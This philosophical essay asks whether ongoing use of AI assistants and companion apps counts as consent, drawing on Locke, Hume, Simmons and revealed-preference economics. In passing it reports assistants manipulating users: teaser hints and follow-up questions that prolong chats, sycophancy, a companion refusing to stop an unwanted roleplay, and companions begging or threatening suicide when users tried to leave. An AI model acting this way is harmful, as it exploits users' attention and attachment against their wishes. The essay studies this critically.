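# Does Continued Use of an AI Assistant Count as Consent?

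## The argument from continued use to consent

An AI assistant is a program that replies to what a person types or says. It writes its replies with a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow others. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that people ask about spreadsheets, recipes and rashes. Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, which their makers sell for friendship, romance or emotional support. A note from the European Parliament's research service, *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), describes companion apps as designed for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions".

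People keep coming back to both kinds of assistant. Companies and many commentators take this as a sign that users like what they get, and sometimes as a sign that users have agreed to it. But an assistant can also do things in the conversation that make people stay longer. If the assistant's behavior causes some of the use, it is unclear how much that use shows about what the user wants or has permitted.

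Suppose Mara opens an assistant every evening to plan the next day. After four useful exchanges she has her list, and she types goodnight. The assistant replies with a question, or hints that she has overlooked something about Thursday. She answers, and sixteen exchanges later she puts the phone down. Nobody makes her keep talking, and she opens the app again the next evening.

Someone who thinks Mara has nothing to complain about could argue as follows:

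1. Mara keeps using the assistant, and she could stop.
2. What a person keeps choosing while free to stop is what she prefers.
3. Knowingly choosing an arrangement one prefers is consenting to it.
4. So Mara consents to how the assistant treats her, including how it shapes her behaviour.

The argument is stronger than it may look. Mara can close the app at any moment and easily switch to another assistant. We ordinarily learn what adults want by watching what they choose, and the usual alternative is to have somebody else decide for them. People also agree to many things without saying so.

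Still, each step has a weakness. Mara keeps choosing this assistant over no assistant, or over a rival. Nobody has offered her the same assistant with one difference, that it answers "goodnight" with "goodnight", so her continued use can't show which of the two she would prefer. The third premise also depends on the word "knowingly". Mara knows that the assistant asks her questions, but she may not know whether anyone designed them to keep her talking, or whether the product is still the one she started with. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, retired a set of models in March 2026, existing conversations carried on automatically with their successors, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

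The argument may also be circular. Mara's behaviour is the evidence for excusing the assistant's influence on that same behaviour, and sixteen of the twenty exchanges came after the influence began. This doesn't refute the argument, since people can consent to being influenced, as they do when they hire a personal trainer. But the sixteen later exchanges can't simply be treated as the same kind of evidence as the first four.

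### Evidence and permission

The argument runs together two different readings of Mara's use.

On the evidence reading, her use is evidence of what she wants or of what is good for her. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stated this view clearly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "People use stuff that's valuable for them." In his experience, when a person finds something they do really valuable and an outsider thinks it is bad, the person is usually right and the outsider hasn't yet understood why. He allows that products occasionally go wrong, but his default is to trust the user.

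A lot of product design relies on this reading, and much of it is harmless. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spends on an answer at two of its settings, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It would be strange to require users' written consent for such a change.

On the permission reading, her use is an act that removes a moral complaint she would otherwise have. People seldom state this reading outright. They tend to imply it dismissively, by saying that she could always close the app.

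Either reading can be true without the other. A bookshop may correctly infer from a customer's purchases that she loves crime novels, but this does not give it permission to charge her card for the next one. A boxer who steps into the ring permits his opponent to hit him, but this is not evidence that the blows are good for him. In Mara's case, the provider might be right that she enjoys the late chat and still have no permission to time its hints for when she is tired. If the app instead had a setting marked "keep me talking after I say goodnight", and Mara had knowingly switched it on, she would have given permission, even for the nights she regrets.

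The permission reading also assumes that there is something to permit. A person consents when she permits something that would otherwise wrong her or need her permission, and a waiter doesn't need a diner's consent to ask whether she would like dessert. Rather than use the numbered argument, a defender of the assistant may prefer to say that a question at the end of a reply is just conversation, that Mara is free to ignore it, and that she never had a complaint for her consent to remove. Critics then have to explain what the assistant does to Mara beyond asking, and much of the dispute depends on whether they can.

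### Use, preference, endorsement, welfare

The words in the argument slide into one another easily, so it helps to pull them apart.

Use is what the user did, such as sending messages, spending time and coming back on other days. When companies measure it, they call it engagement. A clerk whose employer accepts expense claims only through a chatbot uses it every week, but would go back to the paper form if allowed.

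A preference ranks options. If a cook has two assistants on his phone and always opens the same one for recipes, he prefers it to the other, at least for that. He has probably never asked himself whether he approves of the habit.

To endorse a preference is to approve of having it. A student who would rather chat than sleep at midnight, but wishes every morning that she had stopped at eleven, doesn't endorse her preference. Patel raised this difference with Zuckerberg. Patel agreed that people who do something probably think it is good for them, but doubted whether TikTok users would say they are happy with how much time they spend there. Zuckerberg moves from what people use to what they "think" is valuable without noting the difference, though what people think is valuable is a much better reason for deference than what they use.

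Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and people can endorse things that are bad for them. For example, a man with chest pains might ask an assistant for reassurance every day, feel on reflection that this is sensible, and therefore never see a doctor. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the think tank European Policy Centre, describes a milder case. In a randomised trial with 3,532 participants, those assigned to use an AI more often reported a stronger desire to use it but no measurable gain in well-being. It would have been wrong to infer from their demand that they had benefited, although the lack of a measurable gain doesn't show that they were harmed.

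Consent differs from all of these because it is something a person does. A tenant might be happy to have the landlord come in and fix the boiler, and might be better off for it. But if the landlord lets himself in without asking while she is out, she still hasn't consented.

Mara's twenty exchanges a night are compatible with almost any of these positions. She may prefer the long evenings, endorse them and sleep well, or she may be willing to pay to have the assistant stop after the list.

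### How an assistant affects use, and who gains

An assistant can lengthen a conversation by ordinary means, such as warmth and flattery. If the replies sound like a friend's, closing the app feels a little like walking out on someone, and Goutbeek cites users who felt guilty for not giving their AI companions enough attention. Flattery can keep people talking because most of them enjoy having their plans praised. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because the replies had become overly agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

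Follow-up questions keep people talking because a question seems to call for an answer, and hints of something untold do so because people want to know what it is. Mara's assistant is invented, but real assistants have talked this way. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", and gave "You'll never believe…" as one example. In experiments on companion apps, some replies to a farewell kept people talking.

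Memory gives Mara a reason to return to the assistant and not switch to a competitor, because she doesn't have to tell it about her dentist and her sister again. Notifications start conversations that the user had not planned to have.

All of these can be good service. "Do you need to leave by eight to make the dentist?" is a follow-up question that prolongs the conversation, and it is also what Mara came for. So counting follow-up questions or remembered facts doesn't distinguish help from retention. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by JCOTS, the state's technology commission, lists sycophancy, human-like design, the prolonging of conversations and weak ways to disengage as features associated with emotional and relational risks. It also finds little evidence so far for general causal claims linking such features to those harms. That caution concerns harm, however.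 A feature that had a large effect on how long people stay would still be a problem for the argument from use to consent, even if it had no measurable effect on their health.

With a flat monthly subscription, the provider gains from Mara's sixteen extra exchanges only if the longer evenings make her less likely to cancel, because each reply costs the provider money to compute and brings in nothing extra. Most users don't subscribe, though. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, roughly one in eighteen. Advertising can bring in revenue from the rest, and longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. The company's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. In the same announcement, OpenAI listed total time spent, four times that of the next largest AI app, among the signs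 of its product's momentum.

The provider's remaining gain is data. People tell assistants about their diagnoses and their marriages, and Goutbeek argues that these details make targeted advertising more valuable, so providers profit from designs that draw them out. Goutbeek adds that attachment makes it harder to leave an assistant, just as having a network of friends on Facebook makes it harder to leave Facebook. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, protests from users who had bonded with it led the company to bring it back within days.

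The incentive doesn't prove that a provider acts on it. OpenAI has promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from the assistant's answers, and it cut back the teasers two months after announcing that it would introduce advertising. But although the provider is best placed to say that Mara stays because she likes the assistant, it isn't a neutral judge of her behaviour, because it earns money when she stays.

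### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, including 4% who use them almost constantly. The other half don't use them at all, which weighs against describing assistants as inescapable.

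Most of this use is practical. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them at work. Among all adults, 25% use them for fun, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Adults under 30 use them for emotional support at double the overall rate, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

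Other estimates of companionship use range from under 2% to a third, mostly because they measure different things. Euronews (2025) reported a study of ChatGPT in which just under 2% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. Because this is a share of messages, someone who confides in an assistant once a month barely affects it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led to that use or resulted from it.

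Mara would probably appear in these figures as someone who uses an assistant to plan her day. Goutbeek notes that people who come to rely on an assistant as a friend or therapist often began by using it for productivity, so the line between practical use (42%) and companionship (4%) is less firm than the percentages suggest.

The surveys don't show approval rising with use, either. American adults under 30 are especially heavy users of AI, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that they are more likely than older adults to expect it to affect them personally for the worse. That expectation is about AI in general, so it is only weak evidence of how people regard their own use of a chatbot.

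*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, provides more direct evidence. It covers Americans who use assistants for social, emotional or personal purposes. They make up 27% of adult internet users, under a broad definition that includes using AI for amusement. Within this group, 36% would not miss these conversations at all if they ended, so the premise that they could stop seems safe for them. Another 24% would miss them a lot. One in five has asked an AI whether their own use of AI is healthy or dependent. And 28% have given the assistant instructions about how to treat them, which is much closer to giving permission than continued use alone.

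In the same group, 35% say their assistant sometimes agrees with them too much, and 27% say it sometimes tries to keep them talking. These people have noticed what Mara may not have, and they still use their assistants. A defender of the argument will say that they knowingly accept this behavior. A critic will answer that people can recognize this kind of influence and still give in to it.

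## When staying counts as agreeing

Users who notice that their assistant tries to keep them talking may have agreed to this by continuing to use it. Philosophers call this tacit consent, which a person gives by conduct or by not objecting, without saying so. Most thinking about it concerns governments, because hardly any citizen has ever promised to obey one.

### The highway and the ship

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that nobody comes under a government's power except by his own consent. Few people ever give it aloud, so he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a country tacitly consents to its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway.

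Locke then limits this a good deal. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who sells his land is free to join another commonwealth. A foreigner can live quietly under a country's laws all his life without becoming a member of it, because membership takes an express promise. Locke compares him to someone who stays with a family for a while and must follow its rules until he leaves.

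On this account, Mara owes her assistant's provider at most the good behaviour of a guest. But her use counts as consent only if it gives the provider permission to do something, and a guest who accepts the house rules doesn't thereby permit her host to interfere with her belongings.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, points out that if living somewhere is consent, then everyone in every state consents, including the subjects of tyrants. Likewise, if using an app were consent, every app would have the consent of all its users, whatever it did to them.

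Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply consent". An act can imply consent because it shows that the person would have said yes if asked, or because it would be pointless unless she were ready to say yes. It can also bind her as if she had said yes, just as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions. Mara might well have shrugged and agreed to the follow-up questions if someone had asked her, but nobody did, and her likely agreement doesn't mean she has permitted them.

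The baseball case may suit the provider better. Mara gets a useful service, perhaps for free, and one could argue that it is fair for her to put up with some attempts to keep her using it. Simmons would call that an argument from fairness or gratitude, which doesn't depend on Mara's consent. It might be a good argument, but someone would still have to show how much she should tolerate in return for a to-do list.

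Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke more kindly, taking tacit consent to be a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. This version seems the most usable for assistants. We can presume that Mara is happy to be in the conversation and to answer questions until there is evidence that she isn't, such as her typing goodnight.

David Hume gave the classic reply to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that staying can imply consent only where a person thinks that "the matter depends on his choice", and that most people believe they were born owing allegiance. The person must also be able to leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume writes that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule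 by remaining, though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

Mara is much better off than Hume's sleeper. She chose to start using the assistant, can easily leave, and has another one to switch to. Critics of assistants should admit that Hume's objection mostly doesn't apply to her. It applies more strongly to people who became attached without intending to. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, all the interviewees and most of the survey respondents said companionship wasn't their goal when they started using AI.

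Hume also writes that the "truest tacit consent" of this kind comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws.

### Any objections?

Simmons thinks tacit consent is real. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether there are any objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented to the change as surely as if they had shouted "aye", and they have to turn up on Tuesday.

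Besides requiring that consent of any kind be intentional and voluntary, he gives five conditions for silence to count:

1. It is clear that consent is called for, and the person knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and she knows how to object.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy. (It wouldn't be if dissenting board members had to turn a perfect back handspring.)
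5. Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for her.

When Mara signed up and pressed a button, she knew that the provider wanted her agreement. Since then, no one has asked her how the assistant may treat her. The question that follows her goodnight is about Thursday, and so is her answer. The first condition therefore fails for everything after the sign-up. This is the most damaging failure, because the other conditions concern how a person may answer a request for agreement, and they can't be met if no one has made one.

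The board's silence counts as agreement because the chairman made a proposal and then waited for objections. If he had never mentioned Tuesday, and had later remarked that nobody had objected to Tuesdays in ten years, nobody would be obliged to attend. A defender could say that Mara is treated more generously, since she has unlimited time to object and the board had only a few seconds. But without a proposal, her time to object has no set end, so nobody could say whether she had agreed by her third evening or her hundredth.

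An app provider could fix these problems far more easily than a state could. In Plato's *Crito*, which Simmons discusses, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing that every Athenian may take his property and leave when he reaches manhood, and that whoever stays has agreed to obey. Few modern states explicitly ask anyone to make that choice. A provider could ask its users on one screen: "The assistant will suggest further topics when you say goodnight. Do you want this?" The provider would need to set a deadline for answering and explain what silence would mean.

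How easily Mara can object depends on what she objects to. She can close the app in a second, but then she loses the planner along with the hints. To keep the planner and refuse the hints, she needs a setting, or an instruction that the assistant will follow both tonight and next week. Whether she can do this depends on the product, and users sometimes can't. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion apps, includes an account of a user who told a companion to stop an unwanted roleplay. The companion replied that it would continue, so the back handspring is a fair comparison for that user.

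Mara would lose little by objecting. If she left, she would have to tell a new assistant about her dentist and her sister. Simmons thinks board members' silence would still count as consent even if they feared losing their lift to the station by annoying the chairman, and Mara's loss is about that size. But he thinks silence wouldn't count if members could object only by resigning and forfeiting their benefits. When users can refuse the hints only by leaving the app, refusing is a kind of resignation, and whether staying counts as agreeing then depends largely on what they would lose.

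Some users would lose a lot by leaving. Simmons doubts that even a formal choice could turn residence into consent, because home, family and friends matter most to people and can't be "packed on the boat with one's books and television set". Users may also be unable to take a companion with two years of shared jokes to another service. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, users felt such a loss as the disappearance of a particular partner. The philosopher Joseph Tussman, whom Simmons is answering, held that an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a choice involuntary. That is surely true for most people who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets.

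### In the mind or out loud

Some philosophers reject the assumption so far that consent is something a person does. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) argues that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that outward signs are only evidence of it. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) disagree with one another about which attitude counts as consent, but agree that a person can consent without telling anyone.

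If they are right, Mara doesn't consent just by staying. She has consented if she has privately waived her objection to being kept talking, but not if she resents it. Her use looks the same either way, so it is poor evidence of consent. She can also hardly waive an objection to hints that she mistakes for afterthoughts. Alexander himself says that how much a person must know in order to consent is a difficult and undertheorised question.

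Dougherty (2019), by contrast, argues in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that consent always requires outward behaviour, and requires communication when the stakes are high. He imagines two shy people who are each willing to have sex but don't say so. The man assumes that the woman would refuse if she were unwilling. Dougherty thinks her failure to protest is too ambiguous to count as consent, although it would be much worse for the man to act against her will.

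Mara types replies, which is more than failing to protest, but they are about her week and don't address consent. Dougherty would accept behaviour that falls short of communication as consent if the stakes are low, so someone who thinks staying counts as agreeing can say that twenty minutes of a planner's evening don't require formal consent. That is plausible for Mara, but less so for someone whose AI companion is becoming the main relationship in her life.

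The philosopher Joseph Raz's view helps the defender a little more. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a short online summary, Raz counted any behaviour as consent if the person does it believing that it changes what others may or must do, and that observers will understand it that way. Someone who walks into a park past a notice of the rules has consented to them, even if he came only to enjoy himself. By this test, Mara needn't intend to consent when she keeps typing. She only has to believe that doing so grants something, and for that she would need to have seen a notice.

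Di Nucci's account in *Consent ain't anything* suits the defender best. He argues that people consent if they don't dissent, provided that they are suitably placed to know what is going on and can dissent. On his view, consent is neither an attitude nor an action. Banks and phone companies keep changing their terms, and Di Nucci thinks the many customers who never read the changes still consent and are sensible not to read them. Mara's silence could then count as consent too. But many of these companies have to tell customers about a change, and Mara has received no such message about the hints.

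Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, suggests that both camps are partly right. Acting against what a person wants can wrong her, and acting without any sign of what she wants exposes her to that risk. This seems to fit assistants well. If Mara secretly doesn't mind the hints, her provider hasn't gone against her wishes, but it still risked doing so. A company that takes the same risk with millions of users will almost certainly go against the wishes of some of them.

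### Agreed to what?

Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, uses the example of letting a friend stay in one's summer house. Knowing that the owner consented to the stay isn't enough to determine whether the friend may also bring his partner or his dog.

People who say Mara "agreed" could mean she agreed to any of four things. She agrees to a conversation each time she opens the app. She agreed to the terms once, with a click. Chomanski and Lauwaert note in *Online consent* that many scholars doubt such clicks are real agreement, since most people don't know what they are agreeing to. The click's legal effect is a separate question. She may have agreed to personalisation by switching on the assistant's memory, or she may just never have switched it off. The fourth is the assistant's influence on when she stops talking, and it is hard to find anything she did to agree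 to that.

Agreeing to one use of a fact does not mean agreeing to another. Mara mentioned her sister so that the assistant could help her plan a visit. If the assistant brings up her sister at eleven at night to keep Mara awake, it is using the same fact for a different purpose.

Woodard describes three views of what a person's consent covers. The first is that it covers only what she meant to permit, and the second is that it covers only what the other party correctly understood her to be permitting. The third, which Dougherty proposes, is that it covers what the reliable evidence supports, including evidence the other party has a duty to seek, for example by asking her.

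Dougherty's test helps providers in one respect, because public meaning can override private intentions. If I tell you to bring your dog while imagining a golden retriever, you may bring your labrador. Likewise, if the provider had stated plainly on the sign-up screen that the assistant would try to prolong conversations, it might not matter that Mara had something else in mind when she signed up. But the provider also receives every goodnight she types, and it could easily ask her what she wants. Woodard objects that the test requires so much weighing of context and stakes that it will rarely settle a dispute. That objection is fair for informal exchanges between friends, but a company has less of an excuse for leaving consent unclear when it can ask its users on screen.

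People can also attach conditions to their consent, and Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes two ways of doing this. Mara could limit what she permits. For example, the assistant may remember her appointments but may not bring them up after ten. Or she could make the whole permission conditional, so that the assistant may remember her appointments only if the provider never uses them to keep her talking. If the provider does, it has no permission to keep them at all. An on/off memory setting doesn't let her do either.

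### Influence that nobody can foresee

Mara can probably consent to the assistant's influence even though she can't predict what it will say to her next month. Requiring her to predict it would set a standard that rules out most consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy paper, argues that a person needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to. Di Nucci gives the example of a plumber, whom we let do whatever it takes to mend the boiler, though most of us have no idea what that is. In the same way, Mara could tell the assistant to nag her until she finishes her tax return. She would be consenting to nagging that she can't predict, and it might work better because she can't predict it.

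The plumber's permission is limited to the purpose of the visit. If he also loosens a valve so that the boiler will fail again in March, that isn't part of the job, even if the householder knows nothing about valves. So Mara's consent can cover influence she didn't foresee if it serves what she came for, but not influence that serves the provider's wish to keep her, unless she agreed to that too.

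The two are often hard to tell apart, because one question about Thursday can do both. Perhaps nobody at the company chose the hints, and the model learned to give them in training because users responded to them. In that case, the company couldn't have described the influence to Mara beforehand.

The assistant may also change after she has agreed. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, stresses that a provider can rewrite a companion from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold the provider accountable. In February 2023 Luka, Replika's developer, removed sexually explicit roleplay, and users who had known their companions for months or years found them "cold" and "distant". Character.AI tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024, and characters became evasive without notice.

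Lange concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, for a provider to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to change the companion. His conclusion is about relationships, but that power also raises a problem for consent, because a user who agreed to a companion in January hasn't agreed to the one that replaces it in February. The user could agree in advance to any changes the provider makes, but that is closer to trusting the company than to permitting any particular influence.

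In *What makes personal data processing by social networking services permissible?*, Wolmarans and Voorhoeve (2022) argue that social networks may trade services for personal data if they offer people sufficiently valuable opportunities, and that users' autonomous consent isn't what makes the trade permissible. They would judge those opportunities by how they work out for users with different decision-making abilities and for third parties. This may be a better defence of Mara's provider than arguing that her continued use counts as consent, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that her staying is what makes the arrangement acceptable.

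### Taking it back

People must be able to withdraw their consent to something ongoing. Mara can withdraw all of hers by leaving for good, or part of it by telling the assistant to stop doing something. When she says goodnight, she withdraws from that evening's conversation. If she then answers the follow-up question, she may have changed her mind and agreed to talk a little longer, but she still hasn't agreed to a policy of asking such questions.

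Leaving an AI companion for good may be harder than closing an app. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation, claimed to need their care and in some cases begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is small, and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted publicly about their experiences, so we can't infer from the study how common this behavior is.

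Leaving can take only one tap and still be hard. If a chairman burst into tears at every objection, his board members could still object, but we could infer little from their silence. Whether this kind of pressure also voids the consent that follows depends on what counts as manipulation.

Leaving also doesn't undo everything, because Mara's provider may still hold what she told it. Locke's traveller, by contrast, is done with the highway when he steps off it.

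### The user who wanted the attachment

Suppose Ines, who is 45, joins a companion app because she wants to become attached to it. She has read about how these apps work, so she knows that the companion will remember her days, speak fondly and say it missed her, and that the company makes money for as long as she subscribes. Nobody has pressed her to join. She has friends, and she can cancel in two taps. She is like Hume's foreigner, who studied a country's laws before he settled there.

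If the sign-up page is honest, Ines meets all five of Simmons's conditions on the day she joins. She knows that the company is asking for her agreement. She can take as long as she likes before the first payment, and she knows that paying completes the agreement. Refusing is easy and has no bad consequences for her. Her consent doesn't depend on silence, because she says yes. She has the attitude that Alexander requires and has performed the act that Dougherty requires. The influence is within the scope of her consent because it is what she came for.

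Ines's case also avoids the circularity in Mara's, because Ines agreed before the app had any influence on her. *Forms and conditions* (Simmons 1998), an encyclopedia entry, excludes consent that others extract by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage. None of these happened to Ines. It would be condescending to tell her that she hasn't really consented.

Her consent can be valid even though she didn't know what the attachment would feel like, since people marry without knowing that either. The passage of time is a bigger problem. The better the app works, the more it will hurt to leave, so letting the subscription renew in the third year is weaker evidence of agreement than letting it renew in the second month. Agreeing to a companion that would miss her also doesn't mean she agreed to one that threatens to kill itself if she leaves, or to a different one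 that the company swaps in overnight.

So Ines consented to a good deal on the day she joined, and her three years of use since then have added very little to that consent.

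## What repeated choice shows about preference

Ines's renewals add little to her consent, but they might still show that she likes what she pays for. Economists' theory of how choices reveal preferences is almost ninety years old.

### A test of consistency

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices, without assuming anything about what goes on in their heads. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another, such as a cheaper one, she reveals that she prefers the first.

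Samuelson then added a condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it for choices of any kind. If a person chooses X from a set of options that includes Y, there must be no set containing both X and Y from which she chooses Y and not X. In symbols, with C(A) for whatever she chooses from the set A:

Suppose X is among the options a person would choose from a set that also contains Y. Then, for any set containing both, if Y is among the options they would choose, X is too.

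Suppose that on Monday Mara can plan her day with her assistant or a paper diary, and she picks the assistant. On Tuesday she can also use a rival assistant. She satisfies the axiom if she picks her usual assistant again, or if she picks the rival, which wasn't available on Monday. If she picks the diary, she violates the axiom, because the diary and her usual assistant were available on both days and she ranked them in opposite orders.

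The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record of purchases passes a test closely related to this one, the baskets can be scored so that each purchase has the highest score of any the shopper could afford. But the scores needn't measure happiness, health or anything the shopper approves of. For example, a man who buys a bottle of gin every night, whatever else the shop stocks, passes the test even if he disapproves of his own drinking.

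Someone who chooses every evening between opening the app and leaving it closed, and always makes the same choice, can't violate the axiom. It is therefore no more impressive that Mara's choices satisfy it over a hundred evenings than over two.

Her behavior after saying goodnight is harder to explain. She chooses to stop when she types goodnight at ten past nine, but a minute later she chooses to continue by answering the question about Thursday. The economist Amartya Sen points out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that if someone chooses x over y and then promptly does the opposite, the theorist must say either that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing. A defender of the assistant could add that the options changed, since continuing with an unresolved hint isn't the same as continuing without one. But none of these explanations implies that she wanted a long conversation all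 along.

Sen doubts that anyone can apply the consistency test cleanly to daily life. People like variety, so a single act is often the wrong unit to judge, and over time it gets hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. Sen (1993) later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims or norms.

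An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this plausible. A man visiting a friend stays for tea when he could go home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. He chose tea over home and then home over tea, which breaks the axiom. His choice is still sensible, because he learned something about his friend from the offer. Likewise, a user might stop using an assistant when it adds a romance mode, even though she would never have to open it.

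### What goes into a choice

The second premise of the argument for Mara's consent was that a person prefers what she keeps choosing while free to stop. Economists sometimes make this true by definition, and Sen objects that a person can then hardly avoid maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist or a saint. If "prefers" just means "chooses", the premise is only that Mara keeps choosing what she keeps choosing, but in the ordinary sense of "prefers" it might be false.

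Sen objects to reading preferences off choices for two reasons. We have other ways to learn what people want, such as talking to them, and a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. He calls it "commitment" when someone knowingly picks what is worse for her because she thinks she ought to. The users who felt guilty for neglecting their AI companions may be an example. If one of them sends a message because silence would feel unkind, the message counts as engagement, but it doesn't show that she wanted to chat.

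The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's best-known complaint, that economists give a person a single preference ranking and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. Sen writes that someone who has no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

Some economists would reply that they never claimed all this. The philosopher Hausman (2012) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as saying that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economics doesn't deal with mental processes, so a revealed preference is only a summary of what someone does. That position seems respectable to forecasters, but it is of little use to a provider, who can predict from it that Mara will be back tomorrow but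 can't tell whether she is glad of it.

Hausman rejects the position itself, mainly because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. We may be able to infer a child's preference from which of two sweets she picks, but a student's choice of degree also depends on what he thinks the degree will lead to. People with the same preferences but different beliefs can choose differently, so we can infer a preference from a choice only if we already know what the chooser believed.

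Mara answers the assistant's hint about Thursday because she believes her list is missing something. Her reply shows that she wants a complete list, but it doesn't show that she wants a longer conversation. This is true whether the dentist has moved her appointment or the hint was empty. If the hint was empty, her reply also shows that the assistant misled her.

### When choices mislead

We still shouldn't ignore what people choose. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) look for a compromise. They separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two often coincide. When a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, Beshears and colleagues think governments should respect her choice and ice cream parlours should cater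 to it.

They also list warning signs that people's choices may not match their preferences, mostly with evidence from retirement savings. One is passive choice. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up for it. Where the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The employees' views about old age probably didn't differ that much. An assistant's memory setting or its habit of ending on a question may also be a default that Mara has never changed. Opening the app every evening deserves more weight because she does it actively.

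Complexity is another reason to doubt that a choice reveals a preference. Participation in savings plans was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. A chat window is simple, so this concern mostly doesn't apply to using an assistant. It does apply to choosing one, because a user would have to compare how several products behave over months, and few people will do that for help with a to-do list.

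The third worry, limited personal experience, applies to only part of Mara's case. People learn quickly from quick feedback. Video renters who paid a late fee, for example, got better at returning videos on time. Savers get little such feedback, and they learn surprisingly little from other people's losses. When employees of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing lost retirement savings invested in their employer's shares, workers at other companies did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers. Mara finds out by Thursday lunchtime whether her plan was any good. But she has no similar way to learn how a year of long evenings affects her sleep or her friendships, because she can't compare it with the same year spent differently.

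Marketing also influences choices. Funds that track the same American share index charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and investors pay the higher fees partly because of good branding. Beshears and colleagues are less concerned about people who enjoy Coke from a Coke bottle even though they prefer Pepsi in blind tastings. An AI assistant's marketing can happen inside the product, since a reply to "goodnight" can be part of the service and also promote the next exchange.

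Their last warning sign is a choice between now and later, where people plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. One of the remedies they suggest favours the provider, because it gives weight to the choices people settle on once they have experience. On this view, Mara's hundredth evening is better evidence than her first, because by then she knows what the evenings are like. It would be better evidence still if we could be sure the assistant hadn't changed her tastes along the way.

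### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. The host might refill the bowl because she seems to love chips, but she may be hoping that he will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, he could refill it without this worry.

Their model describes a platform that shows a user one item after another, such as posts or videos. It also fits replies in a conversation fairly well. The model treats the user as two decision-makers, a reflective system 2 that looks ahead and an impulsive system 1 that reacts only to the current item.

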